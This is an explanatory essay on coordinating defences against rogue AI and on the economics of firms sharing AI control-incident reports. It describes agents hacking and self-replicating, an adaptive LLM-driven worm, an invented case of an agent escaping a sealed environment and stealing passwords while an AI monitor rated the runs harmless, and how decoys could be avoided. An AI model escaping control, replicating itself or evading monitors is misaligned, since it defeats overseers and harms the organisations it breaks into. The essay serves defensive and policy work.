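A joint takedown becomes necessary when no single organization can stop every copy of a rogue AI. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could break into vulnerable computers and set up a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Both were copying Qwen, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). To copy itself, a closed model would first have to obtain its own weights from its developer's servers.

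*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a different attack for each machine. The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, built the worm and ran it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines. Over seven days, it copied itself to about 20 of them on average. It also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training ended.

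This worm presents defenders with the same problem as a model that spread without instructions. It isn't a rogue AI, because the researchers directed it to spread, and a criminal who released something similar would be directing it too. The worm runs its model on the machines it infects, so it doesn't use any company's paid service and no developer can suspend its account. Machines powerful enough to run the model also run it for smaller devices nearby. Guan and colleagues point out that removing any single machine would not stop the spread.

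The tests do not show how such a worm would fare on the open internet, because Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the network common security weaknesses and did not try to make the worm hard to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the results as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden. It also notes that familiar measures still stop the spread, such as isolating infected machines, cancelling stolen credentials, dividing networks into separate parts and installing patches.

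The response to Conficker failed at measures of that kind. Blocking domain names succeeded because a few registries could act on behalf of millions of machines. A worm like the Toronto one has no list of domain names to block, so thousands of separate owners would have to isolate and clean their own computers. Patching would also achieve less than it did against Conficker, since the worm can look for another flaw when one is closed.

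Defenders would have an advantage that the Conficker Working Group lacked, because the worm needs some machines with a graphics processor that can run its model, and these are scarcer than ordinary computers. Many belong to cloud companies, which know who their customers are and could disconnect a machine as quickly as the hosting providers did with TrickBot. If they disconnected enough of these machines, the smaller infected devices would have no model to direct them. The advantage is greatest against worms that use large models, which need several expensive processors. The Toronto worm's model needs only one, and many offices and homes have a suitable computer.

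Such a takedown could therefore involve cloud and hosting companies, internet providers and security firms as well as AI developers. The Conficker Working Group's members recommended a small paid staff, a neutral place for data, rules on publicity, and a plan for an effort that lasts years, all of which a similar group could arrange in advance. After Conficker, ICANN also created an emergency procedure that lets registries quickly get permission to depart from their contracts. Cloud companies could agree on a similar procedure, including whom to call, what evidence to require and how to reconnect a customer they had cut off by mistake. The Conficker group restored the few legitimate websites it had blocked without much trouble, but cutting off a hospital's or bank's computing power for a day would do more harm.

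The legal basis would be less certain than in the botnet cases. If somebody stole a closed model, its developer could try an argument like Microsoft's, that the copies misuse its property. That argument is weak for an open-weight model, because the publisher has given everyone permission to run it. If the system acted without instructions, a criminal investigation may have no suspect, only the owners of the machines it broke into. Where a copy runs on rented computers, the hosting company's terms of service may be the quickest basis for action, because the company doesn't have to wait for a court before suspending an account that breaks them.

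## When competing firms gain from sharing

Many of the companies that fought Conficker feared that cooperating would weaken them against their competitors, but they cooperated anyway. Economists study such choices with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024), a review of the field, counts 12 studies of firms deciding whether to share threat intelligence. The earliest include only two firms, while later ones add more firms and a trusted third party that collects and anonymises reports. These studies are relevant to premise 4 of the argument for pooling knowledge of rogue AI, that firms would contribute despite the harm that exposure could do them.

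### One report between two rivals

Suppose two competing AI developers have each learned something from a control incident that would help the other avoid one. Suppose also that each report would save the recipient $30 million and cost the sender $5 million to prepare. It would also shift competitive advantage worth $15 million from the sender to the recipient, who would learn about the sender's defenses and capabilities. Sending a report would therefore cost $20 million in total, and receiving one would be worth $45 million.

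| | B sends | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends** | Both gain 25 | A loses 20, B gains 45 |
| **A withholds** | A gains 45, B loses 20 | Neither gains anything |

A is better off by 20 if it withholds its report, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both withhold and gain nothing, although each would gain 25 if both sent their reports. When both send, the 15 of advantage cancels out, and each firm saves 30 and spends 5 on preparation.

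*Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) analyses sharing centres as a prisoner's dilemma with any number of members. In the simplest version of the model, each extra member that shares adds to what the others receive, but every member still does better by keeping its own reports to itself.

### Reports that replace a firm's own spending

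A firm may withhold threat information even when it has no competitive advantage to lose. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, showed this with a model of two firms that belong to the same sharing centre. They assumed that a breach costs a firm the same amount whether or not its rival also suffers one, so neither firm gains from the other's breach.

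Each firm chooses its security budget to minimise the sum of that budget and its expected loss from a breach. If its rival shares information, part of the rival's security work also protects the firm. In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of help from the rival replaces a dollar of the firm's own spending. If the firm would spend *x* alone, and its rival spends *y* and passes on a fraction *θ* of the benefit, the firm spends *x* − *θy*.

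Suppose two competing firms would each spend 100 on security without sharing. If each shares information worth half of what it spends, each then spends about 67 and receives the equivalent of 33 from the other, so both save money but are no safer than before.

Suppose A stops sharing while B continues. B gets no help, so it goes back to spending 100. A still gets half the benefit of B's spending, so it can cut its own budget to 50. Withholding saves A money because its reports had been encouraging B to spend less, which left B with less to pass on. B has the same incentive to stop, and if both do, each goes back to spending 100. Gordon and colleagues prove that when firms choose how much to share, the only equilibrium (a set of choices that no firm would want to change alone) is for none of them to share anything.

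A firm free rides when it benefits from other firms' work without contributing its share. Enforcing a sharing agreement between two firms would not entirely solve the problem. Each would still spend less on security than would be best for the two together, because it ignores the protection its spending gives the other. Free riding may also discourage firms that would otherwise share, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*.

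In more general versions of the model, sharing can make firms either safer or less safe. In one of Gordon and colleagues' examples, a firm that receives shared information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves more than the added risk costs it. This complicates premise 2, that pooling reduces harm. Firms could have good reason to value a sharing centre that lowers their costs even if they suffer slightly more breaches.

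As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues suggest that the centre charge each firm for the other's losses and pay it a fixed subsidy. The subsidy equals the losses the centre would expect if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount. A firm that withheld a useful warning would then pay for the damage. But the centre would have to verify every loss and know how spending affects each firm's risk, which would be hard even for ordinary break-ins.

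### Sharing that attracts customers

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful result by including customers in their model. Two firms selling competing products first decide how much to spend on security and how much information to share, then set their prices. Customers have more confidence in a firm when they know a competitor is helping it prevent breaches, so they buy more from it. But shared information may leak and drive away some of the sender's customers.

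Under these conditions, sharing and spending reinforce each other. If one firm shares more, the other shares and spends more too. A firm that commits first also shares more than it would if both decided at the same time, because it expects the other to follow.

The firms share partly to avoid a price war. When A's report makes B's product more attractive, B can raise its price, which lets A raise its price too. Gal-Or and Ghose find that close competitors share more than distant ones, because a price war would do more damage when products are similar. Larger firms also share more, because a gain in customers' confidence is worth more to a firm with more sales.

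Neither firm shares everything, since Gal-Or and Ghose assume that the cost of leaks eventually outweighs the gain in demand. The firms share less than would maximise their joint profits, and the amount best for society is higher still. A sharing centre could help by coordinating how much they share. But if the firms also used the centre to fix prices, they would sell less and their customers would be worse off. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore recommend that the law allow firms to coordinate their sharing but prohibit them from coordinating prices.

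The result depends on sharing making the recipient more attractive to customers. If sharing makes the recipient less attractive, neither firm shares anything. The result also weakens when security costs rise with sales. A report that lowers the rival's per-sale cost lets the rival charge less, which hurts the sender, so firms may free ride again.

### Firms that suffer from each other's incidents

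Firms have another reason to share if a break-in at one endangers the other. Hausken (2007), in *Information sharing among firms and cyber attacks*, calls this interdependence and gives the US telecommunications industry as an example. *Security Investment, Hacking, and Information Sharing between Firms and between Hackers* (2017) expresses interdependence as a number. If it is 0.5, attacks on one firm and that firm's defenses both carry over to the other at half strength.

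Hausken finds that firms share more, and spend more on security, when they are more interdependent. Both also rise as attacks grow, up to a point, and then fall. Firms still free ride, because each considers only its own losses. Regulating sharing alone wouldn't solve this, because firms free ride in whatever they still control. If the law fixed how much they had to share, they could spend less on security instead.

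Suppose that in the game between A and B, an incident at B would also hurt A, perhaps because customers would lose confidence in both companies. By preventing the incident, A's report saves B 30 and also saves A something. If it saves A more than 20, A gains by sending it even if B never sends anything back. For that to happen, an incident at B would have to hurt A more than two-thirds as much as it hurts B.

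Economic models separate these effects in similar ways. *Shall we collaborate?* (2016) describes an earlier model that distinguishes the direct loss to the breached firm, the common loss when the whole market shrinks, and the competitive loss. In the game, the direct loss is 30, the competitive loss is 15, and the common loss is whatever A loses from the incident at B.

Common harm works like the charge that Gordon and colleagues proposed, because it makes a rival's loss partly the firm's own. With common harm, though, no sharing centre has to calculate or collect a charge.

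### Why the models disagree

| | Gordon and colleagues | Gal-Or and Ghose | Hausken |
|---|---|---|---|
| What connects the firms | Each firm's security work can protect the other | Customers compare their products, and each firm's security work can help the other | An attack on one can spread to the other |
| How sharing and spending interact | They replace each other | They reinforce each other | They replace each other, though both rise with interdependence |
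| Sharing without outside pressure | None | Some, but less than would be best for the firms together | Some, with free riding |
| What would increase it | A charge for the other firm's losses | Similar products, larger firms and more confident customers | More interdependence |

Gal-Or and Ghose attribute their disagreement with Gordon and colleagues over free riding mainly to how the two models treat customer demand. In Gordon and colleagues' model, information from a rival affects only the chance of a breach, and the more a firm receives, the less it gains from spending another dollar on security. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, a firm also wins customers by spending more on security and by receiving more information. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether customers know and care that firms are sharing.

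A second assumption concerns how shared information affects a firm's own spending. Gordon and colleagues note that if a rival's information made a firm's own spending more effective, the firm would spend more. A finished patch can save a firm work, while a warning that thieves are sending fake invoices may give it a reason to pay for a better mail filter. A sharing centre may handle both kinds of information, so neither model has to hold for everything its members share.

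### Sharing over many rounds

So far, A and B have made their choice only once. Members of a sharing centre make it repeatedly, so a firm that withholds a report today may not receive one tomorrow. Whether that risk deters the firm depends on its discount factor, which is how much it values gains in the next round relative to gains now. A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 values a gain of 1 in the next round as much as a gain of 0.9 now.

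Suppose each firm sends reports until the other withholds one, then stops for good. If both always send, each gains 25 in every round. With a discount factor of *δ*, those gains are worth 25/(1 − *δ*) today. A firm that withholds its report gains 45 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing holds when 25/(1 − *δ*) is at least 45, which requires *δ* to be at least 20/45, or about 0.44. The firm in effect gives up 20 now to receive a report worth 45 in the next round.

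Common harm makes sharing easier to sustain, even when that harm is too small to justify sharing on its own. If each report also saves its sender 10, the net cost of sending it is only 10, and the minimum discount factor falls to 10/45, or about 0.22.

The threat works only if firms notice cheating. In the case without common harm, the necessary discount factor rises from 0.44 to about 0.62 if B has a 50% chance of noticing each time A withholds a report, and to 0.89 if the chance is 10%. Counting contributions, as the Cyber Threat Alliance does, would not reveal a missing report.

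Naghizadeh and Liu show that sufficiently patient firms can sustain nearly full sharing even when cheating is detected imperfectly. In their model, a monitor, such as a government body or a research group, publicly rates how honest each firm's reports are, but it sometimes misses cheating and sometimes accuses an honest firm. Firms sustain sharing by responding to these ratings. In an example with two firms, a bad rating for only one of them lowers its expected future gains and raises the other's. If both get good ratings, nothing changes. The firms could also sustain sharing without a monitor if they could tell each other whom they suspected.

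These results show that lasting cooperation is possible, but they don't show that firms will achieve it. If each firm expects the other never to send anything, withholding remains the best choice in every round.

### Evidence from real firms

Researchers have tested these models much less than they have developed them. *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing* (Laube and Böhme, 2017), a survey of the literature, found that many theoretical studies assume sharing is beneficial and that empirical checks are often missing.

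Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident. Fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. These results are consistent with free riding, but ISACs were still new, and many of the companies may not have belonged to one. The survey also can't distinguish free riding from fear of bad publicity.

Other studies support individual assumptions. Naghizadeh and Liu cite two that found that companies' market value fell after they announced a breach, so disclosure can be costly. They also cite evidence that identity theft declined after governments required companies to disclose breaches. That benefit came from laws on disclosure to people outside the industry, so it is weak evidence of whether competitors would voluntarily warn each other.

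The models make opposite predictions that researchers could test. If Gordon and colleagues are right, firms should spend no more on security after they start receiving shared information, and probably less. If Gal-Or and Ghose are right, they should spend more, and firms with similar products should share the most. A test would have to account for other reasons firms change their security budgets. For example, a recent attack might lead a firm both to spend more and to join a sharing centre.

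### Which case fits rogue AI

The most severe incidents fit the common-harm case best. Suppose an AI system escaped its developer's control and cost every other developer 10,000 through direct attacks, lost customers or an emergency ban. A report that reduced the chance of this by more than 0.2 percentage points would save its sender more than 20 on average, so the sender should share it even with a rival that never shares anything back.

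Most incidents so far have caused much less common harm. When OpenAI's agents left messages on a chemistry teacher's website, a competitor had little reason to fear for its own business and might have hoped to gain a few customers. Neither developer has a business reason to consider the harm to the teacher unless it leads to a lawsuit, a new law or bad publicity. Developers therefore have the weakest immediate incentive to share reports of minor incidents and near misses, even though they could produce these reports most often and such events supply most of the evidence about how a severe incident might begin.

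Doubt about the threat weakens the incentive further. If a developer thinks there is only a 5% chance that an AI system could ever cause damage on the scale of 10,000, a report has to reduce the risk by 20 times as much to be worth sending. If such a disaster is possible, the report would have to make it less likely by more than four percentage points. Two companies with the same evidence could therefore make different choices because one takes the danger more seriously.

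Without enough common harm, developers have to rely on getting reports in return, and doubt about whether those reports will apply to their own models weakens this incentive too. If each firm thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other's report applies, the expected value of receiving one falls from 45 to 30, and the discount factor needed to sustain sharing rises from 0.44 to 0.67. If the chance is one in six, the expected saving is only 5, which just covers the cost of preparing a report, so the firms gain nothing by cooperating.

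When useful reports are rare, firms wait longer between rounds of sharing, so future gains count for less. Suppose a developer values next year's gains at 90% of this year's and thinks the sharing arrangement has a 60% chance of surviving each year. Its yearly discount factor is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, which is high enough to sustain sharing if each firm has a useful report every year. If useful reports come only every two years, the factor between rounds is 0.54², or about 0.29, which is too low.

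Sharing might end because one developer expects to get so far ahead that it will no longer need the others. If two developers knew when their last exchange would take place, neither would have a reason to send a report then, because there would be no future reports to lose. Since each would expect nothing from the last exchange, neither would have a reason to send a report in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Real developers don't know the date, so cooperation need not break down completely. But a developer that believes it will win the race within a year has little reason to value reports promised for later years.

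Cheating would also be hard to detect, because the developer usually has the only transcripts. A temporary restriction would be safer than cutting a firm off for good, which could punish honest mistakes as well as cheating. Anthropic didn't discover its January incident until August, and a rival that learned of it in the meantime might have concluded that Anthropic was hiding it.

The developer's sole possession of the evidence helps in one respect. If the developer has reason to want others warned because it would share in the harm, it has to send the warning itself, whereas a bank that receives a widely sent fake invoice might leave the warning to a competitor that also received it.

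The models' disagreement over spending also matters for AI. OpenAI's July announcement led Anthropic to do more work of its own, which fits the view that sharing and spending reinforce each other. But a ready-made test or detection rule could let a recipient cut its safety budget and spend the money on building a more capable model. Gordon and colleagues count such savings as a benefit, but if an incident at one developer harms the others, the recipient's cuts could leave the sender in more danger than before. Developers could reduce this risk by sharing tests on condition that recipients run them and report the results.

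Sharing may not attract customers to AI developers in the way Gal-Or and Ghose suppose. A bank may prefer an AI agent from a company that learns from its competitors' mistakes. But exchanges through the Frontier Model Forum are confidential, so the bank can see only that a company is a member. A developer could therefore get most of the credit by joining and sharing little. A developer's costs also rise partly with sales, because monitoring more sessions takes more computing power. A report that made a rival's monitoring cheaper could help the rival undercut the sender.

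A legal duty to report could discourage firms from withholding information, but only if the authorities could enforce it. In the game, withholding saves a firm 20. If an auditor had a 10% chance of discovering the missing report, the penalty would have to exceed 200 to make withholding unprofitable. Naghizadeh and Liu describe an earlier model of mandatory reporting to an authority, in which audits and penalties made society better off only under certain conditions, including high interdependence among firms and low disclosure costs. Severe rogue AI incidents could make developers highly interdependent, but disclosure costs may not be low for a developer that has to explain how its agent escaped.

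## What shared intelligence reveals to rivals, and how to limit it

In the sharing game between developers A and B, each report gave the rival a competitive advantage worth $15 million. In practice, this exposure cost depends on what the report contains. A report on a control incident can reveal how the developer detects trouble, what it fails to detect, what its models can do, how it trained them, and which customers or suppliers were involved.

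Some detection methods stop working once others know about them. The Vanguard USA reports that the October 2026 US guidance suggests placing canaries in test environments. These are decoys, such as fake password files, that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. If a developer reports which folder held the decoy, an attacker can avoid that folder, and so could a future model if the report ended up in its training data.

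If a developer reports that it failed to detect something, a rival's sales staff could mention the failure to a bank choosing between the two companies, and an attacker could exploit the same gap until the developer closes it. News of what an unreleased model can do helps rivals plan their own launches and research, although that advantage mostly disappears when the model goes on sale and anyone can test it. Revealing a training method may hurt a developer most, because a rival can go on using it for years. Naming a customer or supplier also exposes a company that never agreed to the report.

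Sharing ordinary security data creates similar problems. *Controlled Data Sharing for Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting* (Freudiger, De Cristofaro and Brito, 2015) warns that it can hurt a firm's competitiveness, reveal negligence and expose private information. Firms therefore share only within small "circles of trust", which take a long time to set up.

### Arrow's paradox

A developer might accept the exposure if somebody paid for its report, but the economist Kenneth Arrow explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) why markets for information work badly. A buyer doesn't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. The seller can't rely on a second customer either, because the first can copy the information at almost no cost and pass it on.

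Arrow suggested that a buyer might judge information by the average value of similar information in the past. But this can drive out the best reports. Suppose half of A's reports are routine, each worth 10 to B and causing A a loss of 5 from exposure. The other half are candid, each worth 50 to B and causing A a loss of 40. B can't tell them apart before reading them, so it offers at most the average value, 30. At that price, A sells only the routine reports. B eventually notices and cuts its offer to 10 or less. The candid reports remain unsold, although selling one would have made the two firms 10 better off combined.

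Members of a sharing centre swap reports instead of selling them, but they still can't judge whether a rival's report will be as useful as their own. Kenneth Arrow suggested that buyers who can't judge a piece of information in advance may rely on the average value of similar information. The Cyber Threat Alliance's points system resembles this approach, because every new indicator earned the same number of points whether or not it ever stopped an attack.

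The paradox is worse for rogue AI because even a summary can give away much of a report's value. A bank can announce that it has the hash of a new malicious file without revealing the hash. But if a developer announces that its agent got online from a sealed test, rivals can immediately start searching their own logs, as Anthropic did in July 2026.

Arrow also saw an advantage in this, because information costs little to copy and society benefits most if everyone can have existing information for free. But free access weakens the incentive to produce more. Control incidents happen whether or not anyone pays to hear about them, but working out why an agent misbehaved takes time and money, and a developer that expects no return may not investigate beyond its own needs.

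### One report, field by field

Developers have no agreed form for reporting a control incident. Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop recommended common formats, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The table shows a report that A might write about an invented incident.

| Field | A's entry | What a defender gains | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
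| Model | An unreleased model, a month before launch, with its cybersecurity safeguards off | A way to judge whether its own models are similar | A's launch plans |
| Task | Training that rewarded the agent when a payroll program passed its tests, in a sealed environment from a named supplier | A reason to check that supplier's environments and any similar reward | Part of A's training method, and the name of its supplier |
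| Action taken | Found an unknown flaw in the software that sealed the environment, got online and copied passwords from a payroll company's server | A warning that its own environments may not be sealed, and a pattern to search for | The model's ability to find unknown flaws and break into a real company |
| Rate of occurrence | 12 of 40,000 runs | The number of runs it needs for a test | The scale of A's training, and how often the model succeeds |
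| How A detected it | A monthly search of network logs, after an AI monitor that reads transcripts had rated all 12 runs harmless | A warning that a similar monitor may miss the behaviour | A weakness in A's monitor, and how rarely A checks its logs |
| When A detected it | 19 days after the first of the 12 runs | An idea of how far back to search | How long an agent can go unnoticed at A |

The rate helps other developers decide how many tests to run. A developer whose model showed the behaviour at the same rate, 12 in 40,000 (0.03%), would need about 10,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Without knowing the rate, the developer might stop after 500 runs and conclude that its model was safe.

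A full technical record would reveal even more. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that an agent's harness, the software through which it uses its tools, is like an aircraft's flight recorder, and that experts with access to it after an accident could recommend better controls. The harness can record every instruction, tool and result. But it is also part of the developer's product, so the developer especially wants to keep competitors from seeing the evidence that would help investigators most.

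### What redaction removes

A cautious lawyer at A might remove everything that could help a rival.

| Field | Redacted entry | What the defender loses |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A general-purpose model | Can't tell whether only more capable models than its own do this |
| Task | Software work in a sealed environment | Can't check for the same supplier or reward |
| Action taken | Reached an outside system without authorisation | Doesn't learn that the sealing software has a flaw |
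| Rate of occurrence | Rare | Can't tell whether a test needs 300 runs or 3 million |
| How A detected it | Removed | May go on trusting the same kind of monitor |
| When A detected it | Removed | Doesn't know how long the behaviour may go unnoticed |

The redacted report still gives other developers a reason to look for agents that got online from sealed environments. That could be enough to uncover past break-ins, but if a developer finds none, the report doesn't help it decide what to test or fix next. The Frontier Model Forum warns that poorly designed sharing produces "low-value noise", meaning information without context or clear relevance. A steady supply of reports like this one would soon become that kind of noise.

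A can do better by making some entries less precise instead of deleting them. Giving the rate as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 hides how many tests A ran. A recipient that plans for the lower rate would need about 30,000 test runs instead of 10,000, which is expensive but possible.

Standard vocabulary also helps limit what a report reveals. In November 2026, CISA updated its form for reporting ordinary cyber incidents to include terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House Review* (2026) explains that this makes it easier for the agency to compare reports. A could use the same terms to describe how its agent got out and stole passwords, without mentioning its internal tools. But those terms can't describe the reward the agent was pursuing.

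A can also send different parts of the report to different recipients. The vendor of the sealing software needs the details of the flaw, and the payroll company needs the list of stolen passwords. The supplier needs to know what happened in its environment so it can warn its other customers. Once these companies have acted, rival developers lose less if A leaves those details out of their version. The remaining facts are that a certain reward came before the break-in and that an AI monitor missed it 12 times. Only other developers could make much use of these facts, but they are also among the most damaging for A to reveal.

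### When the danger is the capability

Some information can't be redacted without withholding the warning itself. A developer that honestly reports that its model broke into a company also reveals that the model can do so, which gives rivals a minimum for the model's abilities. That minimum is highest for the most sophisticated break-ins, which are often the ones other developers most need to know about.

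Incidents that require little skill from the agent are easier to share, because a report of one reveals more about the developer's carelessness than about its model. An agent may find a connection that someone left open, or place an unauthorised order with a payment tool it already had. The October guidance counts exploiting a weakness "introduced by human error" as an example of a control incident, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

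Defenders need to know how often A's agent tried to escape, as well as that it escaped in 12 of 40,000 runs. It may have tried in only 12 runs and succeeded every time, or it may have tried in 30,000 runs and the seal stopped it in all but 12. In the first case, other developers should look for whatever was unusual about those 12 runs. In the second, the agent tries to escape most of the time, and a slightly more skilled model could get out far more often. But sharing the number of attempts would also let a rival calculate how good A's model is at escaping.

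A rival might also learn something from the report that it could misuse. If rewarding an agent for passing software tests made it a skilled hacker, a careless competitor could use the same reward to build one. This danger led Karnofsky to propose sharing some findings only with chosen recipients.

Exposure can benefit the sender. A company that sells AI for finding software flaws may be happy for customers to hear that its model found a previously unknown flaw. Recipients should therefore be a little sceptical of a report that dwells on how clever the agent was and says little about why the monitor missed what it did.

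### Anonymity and limits on use

In a group of six developers, if A removes its name from a report it shares, B still has only five suspects. If the report gives a launch date and names a supplier, the date could narrow the suspects to two and the supplier could then identify A. Removing both details would leave B with five suspects again, but defenders would lose facts they need. Freudiger and colleagues cite earlier research which found that anonymising security data makes it less useful and may still allow someone to identify its source.

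Anonymity also leaves four innocent companies under suspicion. It protects better against outsiders, because journalists and customers usually don't know which developer uses which supplier.

The sender can instead restrict what recipients do with the report, as the Forum's agreement does by allowing only safety and security uses. But no one can easily check whether recipients comply. If B changes its training rewards three months after reading A's report, A can't prove the report was the reason. Arrow thought legal rights over information could give only partial protection, since one item of information is very hard to distinguish from others like it.

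B could reassure A by letting only a few safety staff read the report and recording who opened it. These staff would tell their colleagues what to test or repair without explaining why. But an instruction to retest every environment from one supplier would still suggest that the report concerned that supplier. The staff would also have to understand model training well enough to recognise the danger while staying out of B's own training work, which few good researchers would accept for long.

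### A trusted intermediary

A neutral intermediary could receive A's full report and send each developer only what that developer needs. For example, it might tell only the supplier's other customers to check their environments. If B had described its AI monitor to the intermediary, the intermediary could warn B that a similar monitor had failed elsewhere. It could also pass B's questions back to A, which an anonymous report on its own doesn't allow.

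This partly solves Arrow's paradox. The intermediary can read a report before B does and tell B whether the report is worth having. It can also track how useful each member's reports are, so that a candid report earns more credit than a routine one.

SAFE and the specialist centres at NIST and the NSA could play this role, but an intermediary also creates risks. It would hold detailed accounts of several leading developers' worst failures, which would make it an obvious target for spies. Its analysts would need recent experience training advanced models, so many would come from the developers and might go back. Members would have to trust its judgement about what to leave out, because they could not see the original reports.

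The intermediary can sometimes match firms without seeing their reports. Freudiger and colleagues describe a "semi-trusted" server that receives only an estimate of how much each pair of firms would gain from sharing. The server uses these estimates to suggest partners, who then exchange data directly.

### Waiting until the launch

A could also delay the most sensitive parts of its report. Its model goes on sale in a month, and after that anyone can test how well it finds flaws. A could warn the supplier and the payroll company on the first day, tell other developers about the break-in and the failed monitor within a week, and identify the model after the launch. Project Zero similarly holds back technical details after a patch.

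A launch date is an unreliable deadline, however, because companies postpone launches and never release some models. A fixed date would prevent an indefinite delay, but A might then have to describe the model before rivals could test it.

### Sending a test instead

A could keep the incident to itself and send other developers a test that recreates the situation. The test might be a payroll program that is very hard to repair, in an environment with a deliberate weakness. B gives the task to its own model many times and counts how often the model tries to get out. B learns about its own risk without learning A's model, rate or monitoring failure. If A also sent out tests based on imagined events, rivals could not infer from a new test that something had gone wrong.

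B learns little from a test about how urgent the problem is, because B doesn't know whether the behaviour has already led to a break-in. The planted weakness may also be much easier to find than the real flaw, in which case the test measures how often a model tries to escape but not whether it could escape from a well-built environment. A developer could train its model to pass the test without making it behave better elsewhere. A reckless developer could even use the test to train its model to hack, by rewarding it for escaping.

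A detection rule takes less work to run than a test, but it reveals what A looks for. An intermediary such as SAFE could write rules from several developers' reports, so no rule would reveal one company's methods.

### Comparing lists without showing them

Two firms may want to know whether they have run into the same problem before either says anything about it. Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that lets them compare two lists and learn only which entries appear on both. Suppose A and B each keep a list of the internet addresses, accounts and suppliers connected with their incidents. One version of the method works like this:

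1. Both firms use the same public formula to turn each entry into a number, so that identical entries give identical numbers. They also agree on a large prime number.
2. A picks a secret number, raises each of its entries to that power, divides by the prime and keeps the remainder. It sends the remainders to B.
3. B does the same to A's remainders with its own secret number and returns the results in the same order. It also applies its secret number to its own list, shuffles the results and sends them to A.
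4. A applies its secret number to the list it received from B. Every entry from either firm has now gone through both secret numbers.
5. A looks for results that appear on both lists. Since (*x*^*a*)^*b* equals (*x*^*b*)^*a*, an entry that both firms hold gives the same result whichever secret number came first.

The table uses the prime 23, with 3 as A's secret number and 5 as B's. A's entries are 6 and 10, and B's are 6 and 13.

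| Entry | Held by | After the holder's secret number | After the other firm's secret number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | 9 | **8** |
| 10 | A | 11 | 5 |
| 6 | B | 2 | **8** |
| 13 | B | 4 | 18 |

The two results of 8 match, and A knows from their position that they came from its entry 6. A can't tell from the results alone that B's other entry was 13. With a prime this small, A could find it by trying every possibility, but real systems use numbers too large for this to be practical. B learns only how many entries A submitted, until A tells it the result.

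Other versions reveal less or more than this. One reveals only the number of shared entries, which is enough to decide whether to start a conversation. Another reveals both the shared entries and the records attached to them.

#### A test on two billion attack records

Freudiger and colleagues tested how much such limited sharing could help predict which internet addresses would attack an organisation the next day. They used two months of records from DShield, a service that collects logs of suspicious traffic from volunteers. After they removed contributors that rarely reported, the data contained about 2 billion attacks on 188,522 organisations.

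Freudiger and colleagues picked 100 organisations at random, which gave 4,950 possible pairs. They chose the 50 pairs with the most attacking addresses in common and let the organisations in each pair share only their records of those addresses. A standard algorithm then used five days of records to predict the next day's attacks. They ran it on one week of data and repeated the procedure 100 times with different organisations.

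On average, organisations correctly predicted 105% more attacks with a partner than alone, with gains ranging from zero to 700%. Three other ways of choosing partners, based on how similar the organisations' records were, raised correct predictions by only 37% to 58%. These methods tended to choose partners that knew less, and sometimes chose partners whose records were so similar that sharing added little.

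Pairs that shared everything did only slightly better than pairs that shared only records of common attackers, and their false alarms rose by 55%, compared with 4% for the other pairs. The encryption took about half a second for two lists of 200 entries, so one organisation could compare its list with those of 99 others in less than a minute.

The study measured predictions, so it doesn't show how many break-ins the sharing would have prevented. DShield's volunteers may also be smaller than typical companies. The partners exchanged the times and targets of each attack as well as the shared addresses. Freudiger and colleagues expected a list of the shared addresses alone to be of little use and did not test it.

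#### What developers could match

For rogue AI, the method suits the same kinds of facts that companies share in ordinary indicator feeds. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had routinely compared lists in July 2026, matches on the credentials and outside account that both had on record could have alerted them without either disclosing its investigation to the other. Developers could also compare the names of suppliers whose environments were involved in an incident, or the versions of shared training environments.

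Behaviour is much harder to match, because two companies will almost never describe it in the same words. They could agree on a code for each kind of behaviour, but there might be only a few dozen codes, so A could submit all of them and learn everything on B's list. Supplier names have the same weakness, since A can guess most of them. Freudiger and colleagues assume that firms follow the procedure and submit honest lists, which is a strong assumption about rivals. B could cap the length of the lists it accepts, but a short list of well-chosen guesses would still reveal a good deal.

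Private set intersection also can't warn firms about an incident that only one of them has seen. If A is the only developer whose agent has broken into a payroll company, the comparison finds no match on any other list. The method is therefore most useful for finding out which firms have a problem in common, and those firms still have to decide what to tell each other about it.

### How much would leak anyway

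This caution may be excessive if rivals soon learn the same things from other sources. Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, tests and risks. Researchers move between companies and take what they know with them, which Arrow recognised as a way information spreads. Outsiders post many jailbreaks on social media instead of reporting them to developers, according to MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Victims and journalists have disclosed several break-ins before the developers did.

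Every use of a released model reveals information about it. US officials estimate that unauthorised copying of models' outputs costs American developers billions of dollars a year in lost profit, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. A rival that can learn that much by querying a model has less to gain from an incident report about it.

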